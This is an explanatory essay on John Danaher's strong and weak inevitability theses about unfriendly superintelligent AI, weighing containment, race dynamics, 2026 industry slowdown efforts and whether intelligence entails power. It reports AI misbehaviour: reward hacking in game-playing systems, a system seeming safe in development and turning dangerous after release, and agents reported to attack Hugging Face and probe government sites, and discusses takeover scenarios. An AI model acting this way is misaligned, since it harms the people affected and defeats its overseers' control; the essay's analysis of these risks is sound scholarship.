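# Strong and weak inevitability theses about unfriendly superintelligent AI, and whether intelligence carries power

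## What do the strong and weak inevitability theses say?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best human minds at intellectual work. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, that those machines would design still better ones, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Many writers call this event the technological singularity, a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized. Much of the interest in it comes from the worry that such a machine might have goals that conflict with human goals and might be able to pursue them. The strong and weak inevitability theses are two views about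 whether people can avoid that situation, and they differ over whether great intelligence must bring power.

The usual labels for degrees of machine intelligence come from *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). It uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The labels make sense only if intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Chalmers grants that both assumptions are open to dispute, but adopts them to keep the argument simple. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious.

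In these terms, Good's argument is that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. Chalmers adds the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prohibit the research. His conclusion is therefore compatible with people avoiding superintelligence altogether, and calling its creation inevitable goes further than he does.

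### Danaher's framework of December 2012

The philosopher John Danaher admired Chalmers's article but thought it did not explain clearly and simply why the singularity might be a practical danger. His blog post of 24 December 2012, *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, divides the subject into three theses.

The explosion thesis is that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which each AI in a series creates a more intelligent successor, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. Danaher places three views below it on the same scale, in descending order: that there will be AI+ but no runaway process, that there will be AI of human level only, and that there will be no AI at all. He thinks the difference between the top two positions may matter little in practice, since AI+ would pose many of the same dangers in a milder form.

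The unfriendliness thesis is that any AI+ or AI++ is highly likely to have goals, or act in ways, that are antithetical to human goals. A machine can be unfriendly without malice. One built only to calculate digits of pi would be unfriendly if it took the world's electricity supply to do so. Danaher notes that the word "us" is unclear too, because future people might have different, and possibly better, values than people today. One argument he lists for the thesis is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

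The inevitability thesis is that the creation of an unfriendly AI+ is inevitable. "Evitability", at the other end of the scale, is the view that people can avoid this. Danaher splits each end in two, which gives four positions.

| Position | On creation | On power |
|---|---|---|
| Strong inevitability thesis | An unfriendly AI+ is unavoidable | The unavoidable AI+ is one that can realise its goals |
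| Containment or leakproofing thesis (weak inevitability) | An unfriendly AI+ is unavoidable | It need not be able to realise its goals |
| AI-husbandry thesis | People can avoid an unfriendly AI+ and create a friendly one | No claim |
| Strong evitability thesis | People can avoid creating any AI+, friendly or unfriendly | No claim |

Danaher ascribes the husbandry view to optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He adds that people at the Singularity Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, two groups that studied risks from AI, would like to believe in it. He counts as supporters of containment those who propose an "oracle AI", which only answers questions, or a "tool AI", which computes results for people to act on and does not act itself. (The word "leakproofing" echoes Chalmers's term for a singularity sealed off from the outside world.)

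The two evitability positions are compatible, since people might be able to build a friendly AI+ and also be able to avoid building any AI+. Strong inevitability and containment are incompatible.

### Unavoidable by whom?

Danaher takes his sense of "inevitable" from *Freedom Evolves*, a book on free will by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett wanted people to stop treating "determined" and "inevitable" as the same thing. In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, a 2003 interview with Reason, he used the example of a baseball thrown at someone's head. The ball was "going to" hit the person, but the person saw it and ducked. The ducking may have been as fully determined as the throw. "Inevitability means unavoidability", he said, and people can avoid plenty of things in a deterministic world. He contrasted this with fatalism, the idea that something will happen whatever anyone does.

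Helen Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006) reports Dennett's argument that some deterministic worlds contain creatures that avoid harms, that whatever a creature avoids must have been avoidable, and that not everything in such worlds is inevitable. He asks anyone who still feels that a determined event is inevitable, "Inevitable by whom?" Steward does not accept that the origin of the word can settle the matter, because people also use "inevitable" impersonally to mean that things were bound to go as they did, and everything in a deterministic world is inevitable in that sense.

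Her objection seems right as a point about free will, but it does little to undermine Danaher's use of the word. If determinism makes everything inevitable in the impersonal sense, then human survival is inevitable too if it happens, and the word no longer distinguishes one forecast from another. Dennett's sense is the useful one for a dispute about what people should do about AI, but it requires an answer to his question, and Danaher's definitions do not give one. The answer can change whether an outcome counts as inevitable. In *AI Survival Stories*, a later taxonomy of the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe AI development as a race that no single player can stop, and say that a ban would need the agreement of the whole world. If they are right, an unfriendly AI+ might be unavoidable for each company or government acting alone but avoidable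 for all of them acting together.

Steward's paper also bears on a confusion that later forced Danaher to revise his framework. She discusses J. L. Austin's example of a golfer who misses a short putt and says that he could have holed it. On her account, he is claiming that he had, at the time, an ability that made success likely. "Avoidable" works in much the same way. Calling an unfriendly AI+ avoidable means that somebody has the ability to prevent it, though they may never use that ability. An outcome can therefore be both avoidable and very probable.

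### Where the two theses part

A little notation makes the relation between the strong thesis and the containment thesis easier to see. Let C be the statement that people create an unfriendly AI+, and let P be the statement that people create an unfriendly AI+ that is able to realise its goals. P entails C. Write □ for "it is unavoidable that". Then the two theses come out as follows:

- Strong inevitability: □P
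- Containment: □C, and not □P

If people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI+ with power (□P), they cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI+ (□C), so both theses rest on □C. Defenders of husbandry and strong evitability reject □C and therefore reject both theses. If □C is true, exactly one of the two theses is true, and which one depends only on whether □P is true.

This rendering settles two things that Danaher's wording does not. One is whether the thesis covers each AI separately or all of them together. He writes that the unfriendly AI+ "need not have the ability to realise its goals", as if there were only one. If twenty organisations each built one, each might be able to keep its own AI powerless, yet nobody might be able to ensure that all twenty stay powerless. The containment thesis offers safety only if it covers all of them, and "not □P" expresses that reading.

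Danaher's definition of "unfriendly" covers machines with goals antithetical to human goals and also machines that act antithetically to human goals. A machine that is unfriendly because of how it acts already has some power to act. The containment thesis is therefore mainly about goals. On this thesis, people will unavoidably build a machine with the wrong goals, but that machine might lack the means to pursue them.

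The "need not" in the containment thesis expresses only a possibility. Someone who accepts the thesis holds that people could bring about an unfriendly AI+ without power, but doesn't have to expect that they will. They could consistently think that builders will be careless or in a hurry, and put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent. The thesis on its own therefore offers very little reassurance, though most people who hear that superintelligence is containable would probably find it reassuring.

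How much power a machine needs to have "the ability to realise its goals" depends on what those goals are. Both theses treat this ability as something a machine either has or lacks, but it is a matter of degree, and a machine that fell well short of realising its goals might do great harm in the attempt.

### The definition and the carrying claim

Danaher writes that, on the strong view, "intelligence carries power with it", meaning that any sufficiently intelligent AI automatically has the ability to achieve its goals. We can call this "the carrying claim". Defenders of containment hold that an AI can have intelligence without power, where power is roughly the capacity to act in the real world.

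Neither the strong thesis nor the carrying claim entails the other, although Danaher introduces the carrying claim with "in other words", as though it restated the strong thesis.

The strong thesis could be true even if the carrying claim is false. Intelligence might bring no power by itself, so that a brilliant machine with no network connection, money or equipment would remain helpless for ever. But commercial and military rivalry might also be so intense that nobody could prevent someone from connecting such a machine to everything it needs. In that case, an unfriendly AI+ able to realise its goals would be unavoidable, as the definition requires, but its power would have come from people.

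The carrying claim could also be true while the strong thesis is false. Perhaps any sufficiently intelligent AI would be able to realise its goals, but humanity can refrain from building one, or can build only friendly ones. The carrying claim is only about what would happen if such a machine existed, not whether one will exist.

The strong thesis follows if an unfriendly AI+ is unavoidable and any AI+ automatically has the ability to realise its goals. The carrying claim can supply the second premise, but only if every AI+ counts as "sufficiently" intelligent. If power arrives automatically only at some level far above AI+, the argument does not establish that the machine people unavoidably create will be powerful. The explosion thesis could fill this gap by taking AI+ up to AI++, but someone who accepts AI+ and doubts the explosion cannot use it. The threshold for "sufficiently" intelligent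 must also be defined without mentioning power, because defining it as "intelligent enough to realise its goals" would make the carrying claim trivially true.

If the carrying claim holds for every AI+, the containment thesis is false. Refuting the carrying claim would not be enough to establish containment, however, because people might still be unable to avoid handing over power themselves. A defender of containment therefore has to show both that intelligence does not bring power automatically and that people can withhold it.

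### From the theses to the "AI-pocalypse"

Danaher sorts combinations of views by how alarming they are. The most alarming combines the explosion thesis (or just the view that there will be AI+), the unfriendliness thesis and the strong inevitability thesis. Together, he says, people take these to imply the "AI-pocalypse", in which AI+ takes over and does something very bad. His examples range from enslaving humanity to destroying the world. Someone who expects AI+, thinks it likely to be unfriendly and accepts AI-husbandry has reason for cautious optimism, because on that view people can still steer development towards a friendly machine. Someone who expects AI+ and thinks it will probably be friendly should, in his view, want more of it as soon as possible.

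He does not say what follows if one replaces strong inevitability with containment. Given the definitions, the catastrophe would still be possible but would no longer follow, because the machine might have no means of causing it.

The catastrophic combination is odd because the strong inevitability thesis already contains nearly all of it. That thesis includes the claims that there will be an AI+ and that it will be unfriendly. The other two theses add only the explosion, which Danaher allows a reader to do without.

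He very tentatively estimated the probability that AI+ will eventually be created at about 0.75, and the probability that it will be unfriendly if it is highly competent at more than 0.5. He was most pessimistic about inevitability, because he expected people to build any feasible technology that promises a strategic advantage. That expectation is a reason to accept the premise about creation, which the strong thesis and the containment thesis share. He did not say which thesis he favoured.

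### The revision of February 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, criticised the framework in a comment on the post, and Danaher accepted a significant part of the criticism. His revision, *The Singularity: Overview and Framework Redux*, appeared in February 2013 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In it, he concedes that he had mixed up possibility and probability, since the explosion and unfriendliness theses concerned what will happen or is likely to happen, while the inevitability thesis concerned what people can or cannot avoid. He also concedes that he had presented the inevitability thesis as separate when it was already part of the other two.

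He therefore dropped it. Each of the two remaining theses now comes in a technical version, about what is conceptually and technically possible, and a strategic version, about what is likely given the incentives and institutions that surround AI development:

- **Explosion, technical:** an intelligence explosion is possible. Danaher adds, with thanks to Yudkowsky, that the gap in intelligence between one machine and the next must grow, at least at first, since a series of small equal steps would not be an explosion.
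- **Explosion, strategic:** if AI++ is possible, then AI++, or at least AI+, is highly likely.
- **Unfriendliness, technical:** an AI+ or AI++ could have values and goals antithetical to human ones, or act against them.
- **Unfriendliness, strategic:** if that is possible, any AI+ or AI++ that people create is highly likely to be like that.

Danaher arranges the answers in two decision trees, and the one for unfriendliness has four endpoints. "Optimism" is the view that morality rises with intelligence, so unfriendly AI+ is not a real possibility. "Deflation" is the view that it is possible but highly unlikely under present incentives. "Cautious Optimism" is the view that it is probable as things stand but avoidable with the right changes, and "Doom" is the view that it is probable and people are unlikely to avoid it.

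The revision is tidier, and the charge of mixing possibility with probability was fair. Looking back in *The Philosophy of Intelligence Explosions and Advanced Robotics (Series Index)* (2014), Danaher himself described the old thesis as the claim that an unfriendly AI will be "difficult to avoid, if not inevitable", which is close to a claim about likelihood. But he conceded slightly too much when he agreed that the inevitability thesis was already part of the other two. They include its claims about creation and goals, but not its distinction between an unfriendly AI+ that can realise its goals and one that cannot, so removing the thesis also removed that distinction. The new tree therefore oddly places a person who expects unfriendly AI+, but is confident that its makers will keep it powerless, at "Doom" with people who expect extinction.

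The question of power came back within weeks. Also in February 2013, in *AIs and the Decisive Advantage Thesis*, Danaher set out a "doomsday argument":

1. If some entity is vastly more powerful than humans, and its goals contradict or undermine human goals, then doom for humans is likely.
2. Any AI+ that people create is likely to be vastly more powerful than humans.
3. Any AI+ that people create is likely to have goals that contradict or undermine human goals.
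4. So if there is AI+, doom for humans is likely.

Premise 3 is the unfriendliness thesis. Premise 2, which Danaher calls crucial, now makes the question of power explicit. In his view, an AI+ with unfriendly goals would be no more worrying than unfriendly human beings already are if it lacked the means to achieve those goals and its abilities were no greater than a human being's. The creation of AI+ is now only a condition in the argument.

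Premise 2 is easier to defend than the carrying claim because it requires power to be likely rather than automatic, and it compares the machine with humans rather than comparing the machine's abilities with its own goals. It would also be true if people simply gave the machine its power. Danaher's support for the premise is less secure than the premise itself. He uses the name "decisive advantage thesis" both for the claim that AI+ would be better than humans at the intellectual work of designing machines, which is required for Good's argument, and for the claim that AI+ would be vastly more powerful, which is required for the doomsday argument. Being better at design does not by itself give AI+ the capacity to act on the world. Danaher recognizes at least part of this difficulty when he ends by saying that the advantages must also be of the right kind.

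Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise make power a separate premise. The first premise of their argument for the threat is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four "survival stories", one of these premises fails. Science may hit a barrier, humanity may ban the research, the systems may have goals that keep them from destroying people, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The ban corresponds to Danaher's strong evitability, and the story about goals is close to husbandry. Detecting and disabling is the nearest of the four to containment, but it applies to systems that are already extremely powerful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a system "extremely powerful" if it has the kind of capabilities it would need to threaten human survival. A superintelligence that people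 had built but never given any means of acting is hard to place in this scheme, because it is unclear whether "capabilities" means what the machine could work out or what it could do.

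## Is the creation of an unfriendly superintelligent AI inevitable?

The strong inevitability thesis and the containment thesis share the premise that people cannot avoid creating an unfriendly AI+. This premise combines two claims: nobody can prevent the creation of an AI+, and nobody can prevent at least one AI+ from having goals opposed to human goals. An argument for one claim usually does little to support the other.

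### Feasibility, advantage and incentive

Danaher argues for the claim about creation in one sentence of *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*. If a technology is feasible and might bring some strategic advantage, and people have incentives to create it, then they probably will. He thinks AI+ is likely to be feasible and suspects that it offers both the advantage and the incentives. He isn't sure there are any good ways to avoid this outcome, though he is open to suggestions.

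Chalmers's discussion of defeaters in *The Singularity* covers similar ground in more detail. He assumes that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. A defeater must therefore affect either circumstances or motivation. His "situational" defeaters include a global war, an accident with nanotechnology, and shortages of energy or money, although he expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of AI+. His "motivational" defeaters are disinclination and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also be disinclined to build a successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it worked out that a successor would not serve its interests.

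Chalmers considers the reply that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent machines would be enough to make the explosion inevitable. He accepts that this may be right if that AI+ is the first. If others already exist, they might keep it under control.

He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, but that it is far from obvious there will be any. Both he and Danaher therefore treat the creation of AI+ as largely dependent on what people want. When Danaher says "probably", he is predicting what people will choose, not claiming that they couldn't choose differently. His rough estimates for the creation of AI+ and for its unfriendliness multiply to about 0.4, which is alarming but far from inevitable.

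The argument gets stronger over longer periods, because Danaher sets no deadline. A 2 per cent chance each year that somebody builds an AI+ adds up to about 87 per cent over a century. Chalmers likewise doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. But that figure holds only if the yearly chance stays the same, and the purpose of prevention is to lower it. The figure also includes friendly AI+, and if people prevented AI+ for fifty years, they might learn in that time how to build a friendly one.

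### When a rival might get there first

Chalmers gives the best-known reason for expecting prevention to fail in a footnote to his article. He discussed with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of AI+. The consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to create AI+ first.

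As a simple model of this reasoning, suppose that two states can each build AI+ or refrain. With probability p the first AI+ is unfriendly, and both states lose D. Otherwise it does what its builder wants, so the builder gains G and the rival loses G. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. One state's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | The rival refrains | The rival builds |
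|---|---|---|
| The state builds | (1 − p)G − pD | −pD |
| The state refrains | 0 | −pD − (1 − p)G |

If its rival is building, a state always does better by building too, by (1 − p)G. This is the West Point argument. Refraining wouldn't spare the state from AI+, so for that state acting alone AI+ is unavoidable. Yet both states do better if both refrain than if both build, provided that p is above zero. If pD is greater than (1 − p)G, neither has a reason to build while the other refrains. For example, if p is 0.2 and D is ten times as large as G, a state that built alone would expect to lose 1.2G.

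The model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing and that both agree about p, but a government that thinks the danger negligible will build regardless. The model also leaves out the likelihood that racing makes builders less careful. Still, it shows that the West Point argument is strongest when p is small. As p approaches 1, it matters less who finishes first, because an unfriendly AI+ would be as bad for its builder as for everyone else. Someone who is nearly certain that AI+ would be unfriendly therefore has little reason to build it just to keep a rival from getting there first.

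The same reasoning applies to companies. Aguirre (2025), a physicist who wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, agrees in *Keep the Future Human* that competition makes it very difficult for any party to stop alone. He concludes that governments would have to stop the companies and then make agreements to stop themselves.

### Would an AI+ be unfriendly?

Even if somebody is certain to build an AI+, it might be friendly. The main argument that it would be unfriendly, which Danaher calls the "Vastness of Mindspace Argument", is that most of the vast range of possible AI+ minds have values opposed to human ones, so any AI+ is highly likely to have such values. He considers the argument flawed because it assumes all these minds are equally probable.

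Suppose that only one possible mind in a million is friendly. If engineers picked a mind at random, they would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a friendly one. But methods that favoured friendly minds could produce one nine times in ten, however rare such minds are. The argument therefore needs a premise about which minds developers' methods tend to produce, and the size of the space of possible minds doesn't provide one.

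Danaher then turns to the claim that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, which Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong developed as the orthogonality thesis. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain that Bostrom's case for the thesis treats intelligence as skill at finding the best means to an end. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a sufficiently clever machine to work out what is right and then do it. But the thesis doesn't repair the mind-space argument, because it implies only that certain combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and the argument still lacks a reason to think them probable.

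Some philosophers reject even the possibility claim for machines capable of threatening humanity. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept orthogonality for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but they argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included the ability to reflect on its own goals. Such a machine would seek ethical coherence and might not keep its original goal. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. Danaher believes that benevolence should increase with intelligence, but he isn't confident enough to rely on it.

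Evidence about how developers actually give machines their goals is more useful. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain those goals, so they won't be arbitrary. That could make friendliness more likely than the mind-space argument suggests, but researchers have also documented training going wrong. Bales and colleagues describe a system that earned points in a boat-racing game and learned to circle around collecting them instead of winning the race. Another system learned to collect shields as protection from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. These failures show that training can produce a goal that nobody chose, which is a better reason for worry than the number of possible minds. However, they occurred in small systems playing games, and they don't show that similar failures in an AI+ would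 be impossible to prevent.

The premise is also true if developers create even one unfriendly AI+. If they build n AI+ systems, and each independently has a probability u of being unfriendly, the chance that at least one is unfriendly is 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ. With u at 10 per cent and n at twenty, this is about 88 per cent. The failures might not be independent, and an early friendly AI+ might help prevent later unfriendly ones. But someone who thinks careful developers usually succeed can still expect an unfriendly AI+ eventually, unless something limits how many developers try.

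In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out some tension between the claim that AI+ will be unfriendly and the claim that incentives will lead people to build it. If a kind of AI would do its own creators far more harm than good, they have no more reason to build it than to build any other useless machine. They might still build it by mistake, or because they wrongly expect to benefit, or because the harm would come late and they care more about a chance of scientific success. Bales and colleagues add that a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only after its release. Danaher's argument therefore requires people to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI+ would give them an advantage, and convincing them otherwise would weaken the incentive to build it.

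### Technologies that people held back

Grace also disputes the assumption that people build whatever is valuable and feasible. She lists technologies, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning, that she thinks have substantial economic value. Concerns about safety or ethics appear to have made their progress or use much slower than it could have been. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

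Some technologies were delayed without anyone deciding to hold them back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Grace guesses that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

Grace's examples are good evidence against the view that technology follows a fixed path. They are weaker evidence about AI+, because most of them concern slower progress or limited use, and the inevitability premise is about whether anyone creates AI+ at all. She counts nuclear non-proliferation as an impressive case of coordination, but several states have nuclear weapons. Genetic modification of humans seems the closest parallel. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued it, without any explicit agreement, even though it could make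 them more competitive. Yet a scientist in China edited the genes of babies and went to prison for it. Near-universal restraint kept the practice rare but did not prevent the first case, and the first case might be the one that matters for AI+.

Aguirre would reply that a rogue scientist could not build an AI+ in an ordinary laboratory. The only known way to make powerful general AI requires an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch those chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Security features in the chips would help enforce the limits, for instance by revealing a chip's location or shutting it down unless it regularly received a new licence. He thinks a hard cap could probably prevent a runaway to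 superintelligence, though it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

This is the most concrete case that unfriendly superintelligence is avoidable, and it has two weak points. It depends on AI+ continuing to need scarce hardware, so a large gain in training efficiency could undermine a cap that had worked until then. It also depends on China and the United States each deciding that they don't want superintelligence. Aguirre offers the precedent that no military has created an army of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, but he says that militaries chose not to. He concedes that efforts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record.

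### The attempts to slow down in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay reported by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By September he wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting progress. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators, which was the only one of these steps it could take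 alone.

OpenAI had already stopped some of its work. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it paused training again and said it would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

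These decisions are evidence against the idea that a leading company can't control its own pace. The shelved release is weaker evidence than the training pauses, because the inevitability premise is about creation, and an unreleased model has still been created. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's essay, drew the same distinction. He thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

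Governments were less receptive. Alberto's newsletter article, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes China's Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI development. On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord as a voluntary framework of internal controls, internal oversight teams, external auditors and board committees, with no common auditor or method of testing. None of these measures limits how fast a company may advance.

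The United States and China did agree that month to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither measure restrains anyone, but joint restraint is stable only if each side can tell what the other is doing, and the reporting channel might be a small step towards that.

Amodei went further on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones. He wanted the rules to be compulsory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days,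 which Häggström (2026) considers hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check that the six-week delay happened, and that the company released new models throughout the autumn. Both criticisms seem fair, and a company's self-imposed delay of a few weeks is weak evidence that the industry could hold back for years.

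Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The inevitability premise gains support if stopping is infeasible, but not if it is merely undesirable, because then companies are continuing by preference and people could avoid AI+ if enough of them came to prefer something else. His reasons are mostly about undesirability: AI has great benefits, he believes people can build it safely, and authoritarian states must not build it first. Only the worry about authoritarian states bears on feasibility, and it would no longer apply if those states stopped too. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.

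*Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes Ruxandra Teslo telling a New York Times reporter that some people in the industry want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Her remark is second-hand, but it describes the position of a builder in the right-hand column of the payoff table, who gains nothing by refraining while a rival builds. The American and Chinese governments are the obvious candidates to supply that force, but in September 2026 they were willing only to talk to each other about AI, not to slow it down.

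## Is a more intelligent agent more powerful by definition?

If the carrying claim held for every AI+, it would settle the dispute between the strong inevitability thesis and the containment thesis. But "any sufficiently intelligent AI can realise its goals" might be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", or it might be a claim about the world, like "metals conduct electricity". If it were true by definition, it would be impossible to refute, but we couldn't learn from it what a machine in a sealed room could do. Which kind of claim it is depends on what "intelligence" and "power" mean.

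### Definitions that build in success

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects many definitions of intelligence from psychologists. Some concern what goes on in a mind. Lewis Terman, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and a prisoner in solitary confinement can have as much of that ability as anyone. Other definitions concern what a person achieves. R. J. Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own society and culture. On his definition, it is close to a contradiction to call somebody extremely intelligent but unable to get anything they want.

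Legg and Hutter's own definition is closer to Sternberg's: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, whatever those capacities turn out to be. They are aware that success can be a misleading measure, and remark that if survival or number of offspring were the test for animals, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

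They turn their definition into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment produces an observation and a reward, and then the agent acts. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
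- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, a quantity known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
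- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Υ(π) is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weights are necessary because a plain average over the infinite set E is impossible. They are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it gets a high reward in only one fairly complex environment.

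This definition includes success, since V measures it. A more intelligent agent collects more reward by definition, but only as a weighted average over all environments, so it may do worse in a particular one. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and an intelligent player soon learns to say "Yes" every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

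Legg and Hutter also describe a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that doing nothing is as good as any other policy. E also contains an environment that never gives any reward, where even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, does no better than an agent that acts at random. A perfectly sealed room would be such an environment for a machine whose goals lay outside the room. If the shortest description of that room took 100 bits, complete failure there would lower the machine's score by less than 10⁻³⁰ of a point. So on Legg and Hutter's definition, intelligence brings success on average by definition, but the carrying claim is about the particular environment a machine is in.

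### Success relative to resources

Yudkowsky, whose criticism led Danaher to revise his framework, begins with a concept very close to power. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he defines optimisation power as the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering. His blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* explains how to quantify it, at least in theory, by dividing the number of outcomes the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved by the total number of possible outcomes. If there were 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieved its favourite, the result would be one in 1,024.

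A rich or well-connected person of ordinary intelligence can also bring about very specific outcomes. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he leads, not because his brain is the best optimiser on Earth. If intelligence were simply optimisation power, winning an election would make the winner more intelligent.

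Yudkowsky avoids this result by defining intelligence as *efficient cross-domain* optimisation. "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could optimise only chess positions. "Efficient" takes account of the resources used. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises his original post of 28 October 2008 as proposing to divide optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into making the system. Under this definition, a more intelligent agent can be less powerful. Suppose, as a simplification, that what an agent achieves is its efficiency multiplied by its resources. A machine ten times as efficient as its keepers, but with a thousandth of their resources, would achieve a hundredth as much as they do.

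The difficulty is deciding what counts as a resource. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Economic Definition of Intelligence* argued that something is a resource only if spending it on one goal leaves less for another, so what counts as a resource depends on the agent's goals. Computing hardware is hard to classify. Running the same program on a far larger computer makes a machine more powerful but no more intelligent if the hardware is a resource, and more intelligent if the hardware is part of the machine. Two people could agree on every fact about such a machine and still disagree about whether its intelligence or its resources made it powerful.

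Yudkowsky would not settle the question by definition. He gives the example of early scientists asking why fire is hot. They could simply point to the hot, bright stuff coming off the sticks, so it would have been presumptuous to define fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed in. "Choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality," he writes. He also criticises a definition on which an isolated machine improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity increases. One can prove that such improvement is extremely slow, but the proof matters only if a machine needs it to do impressive things in the world, and he thinks it obviously doesn't.

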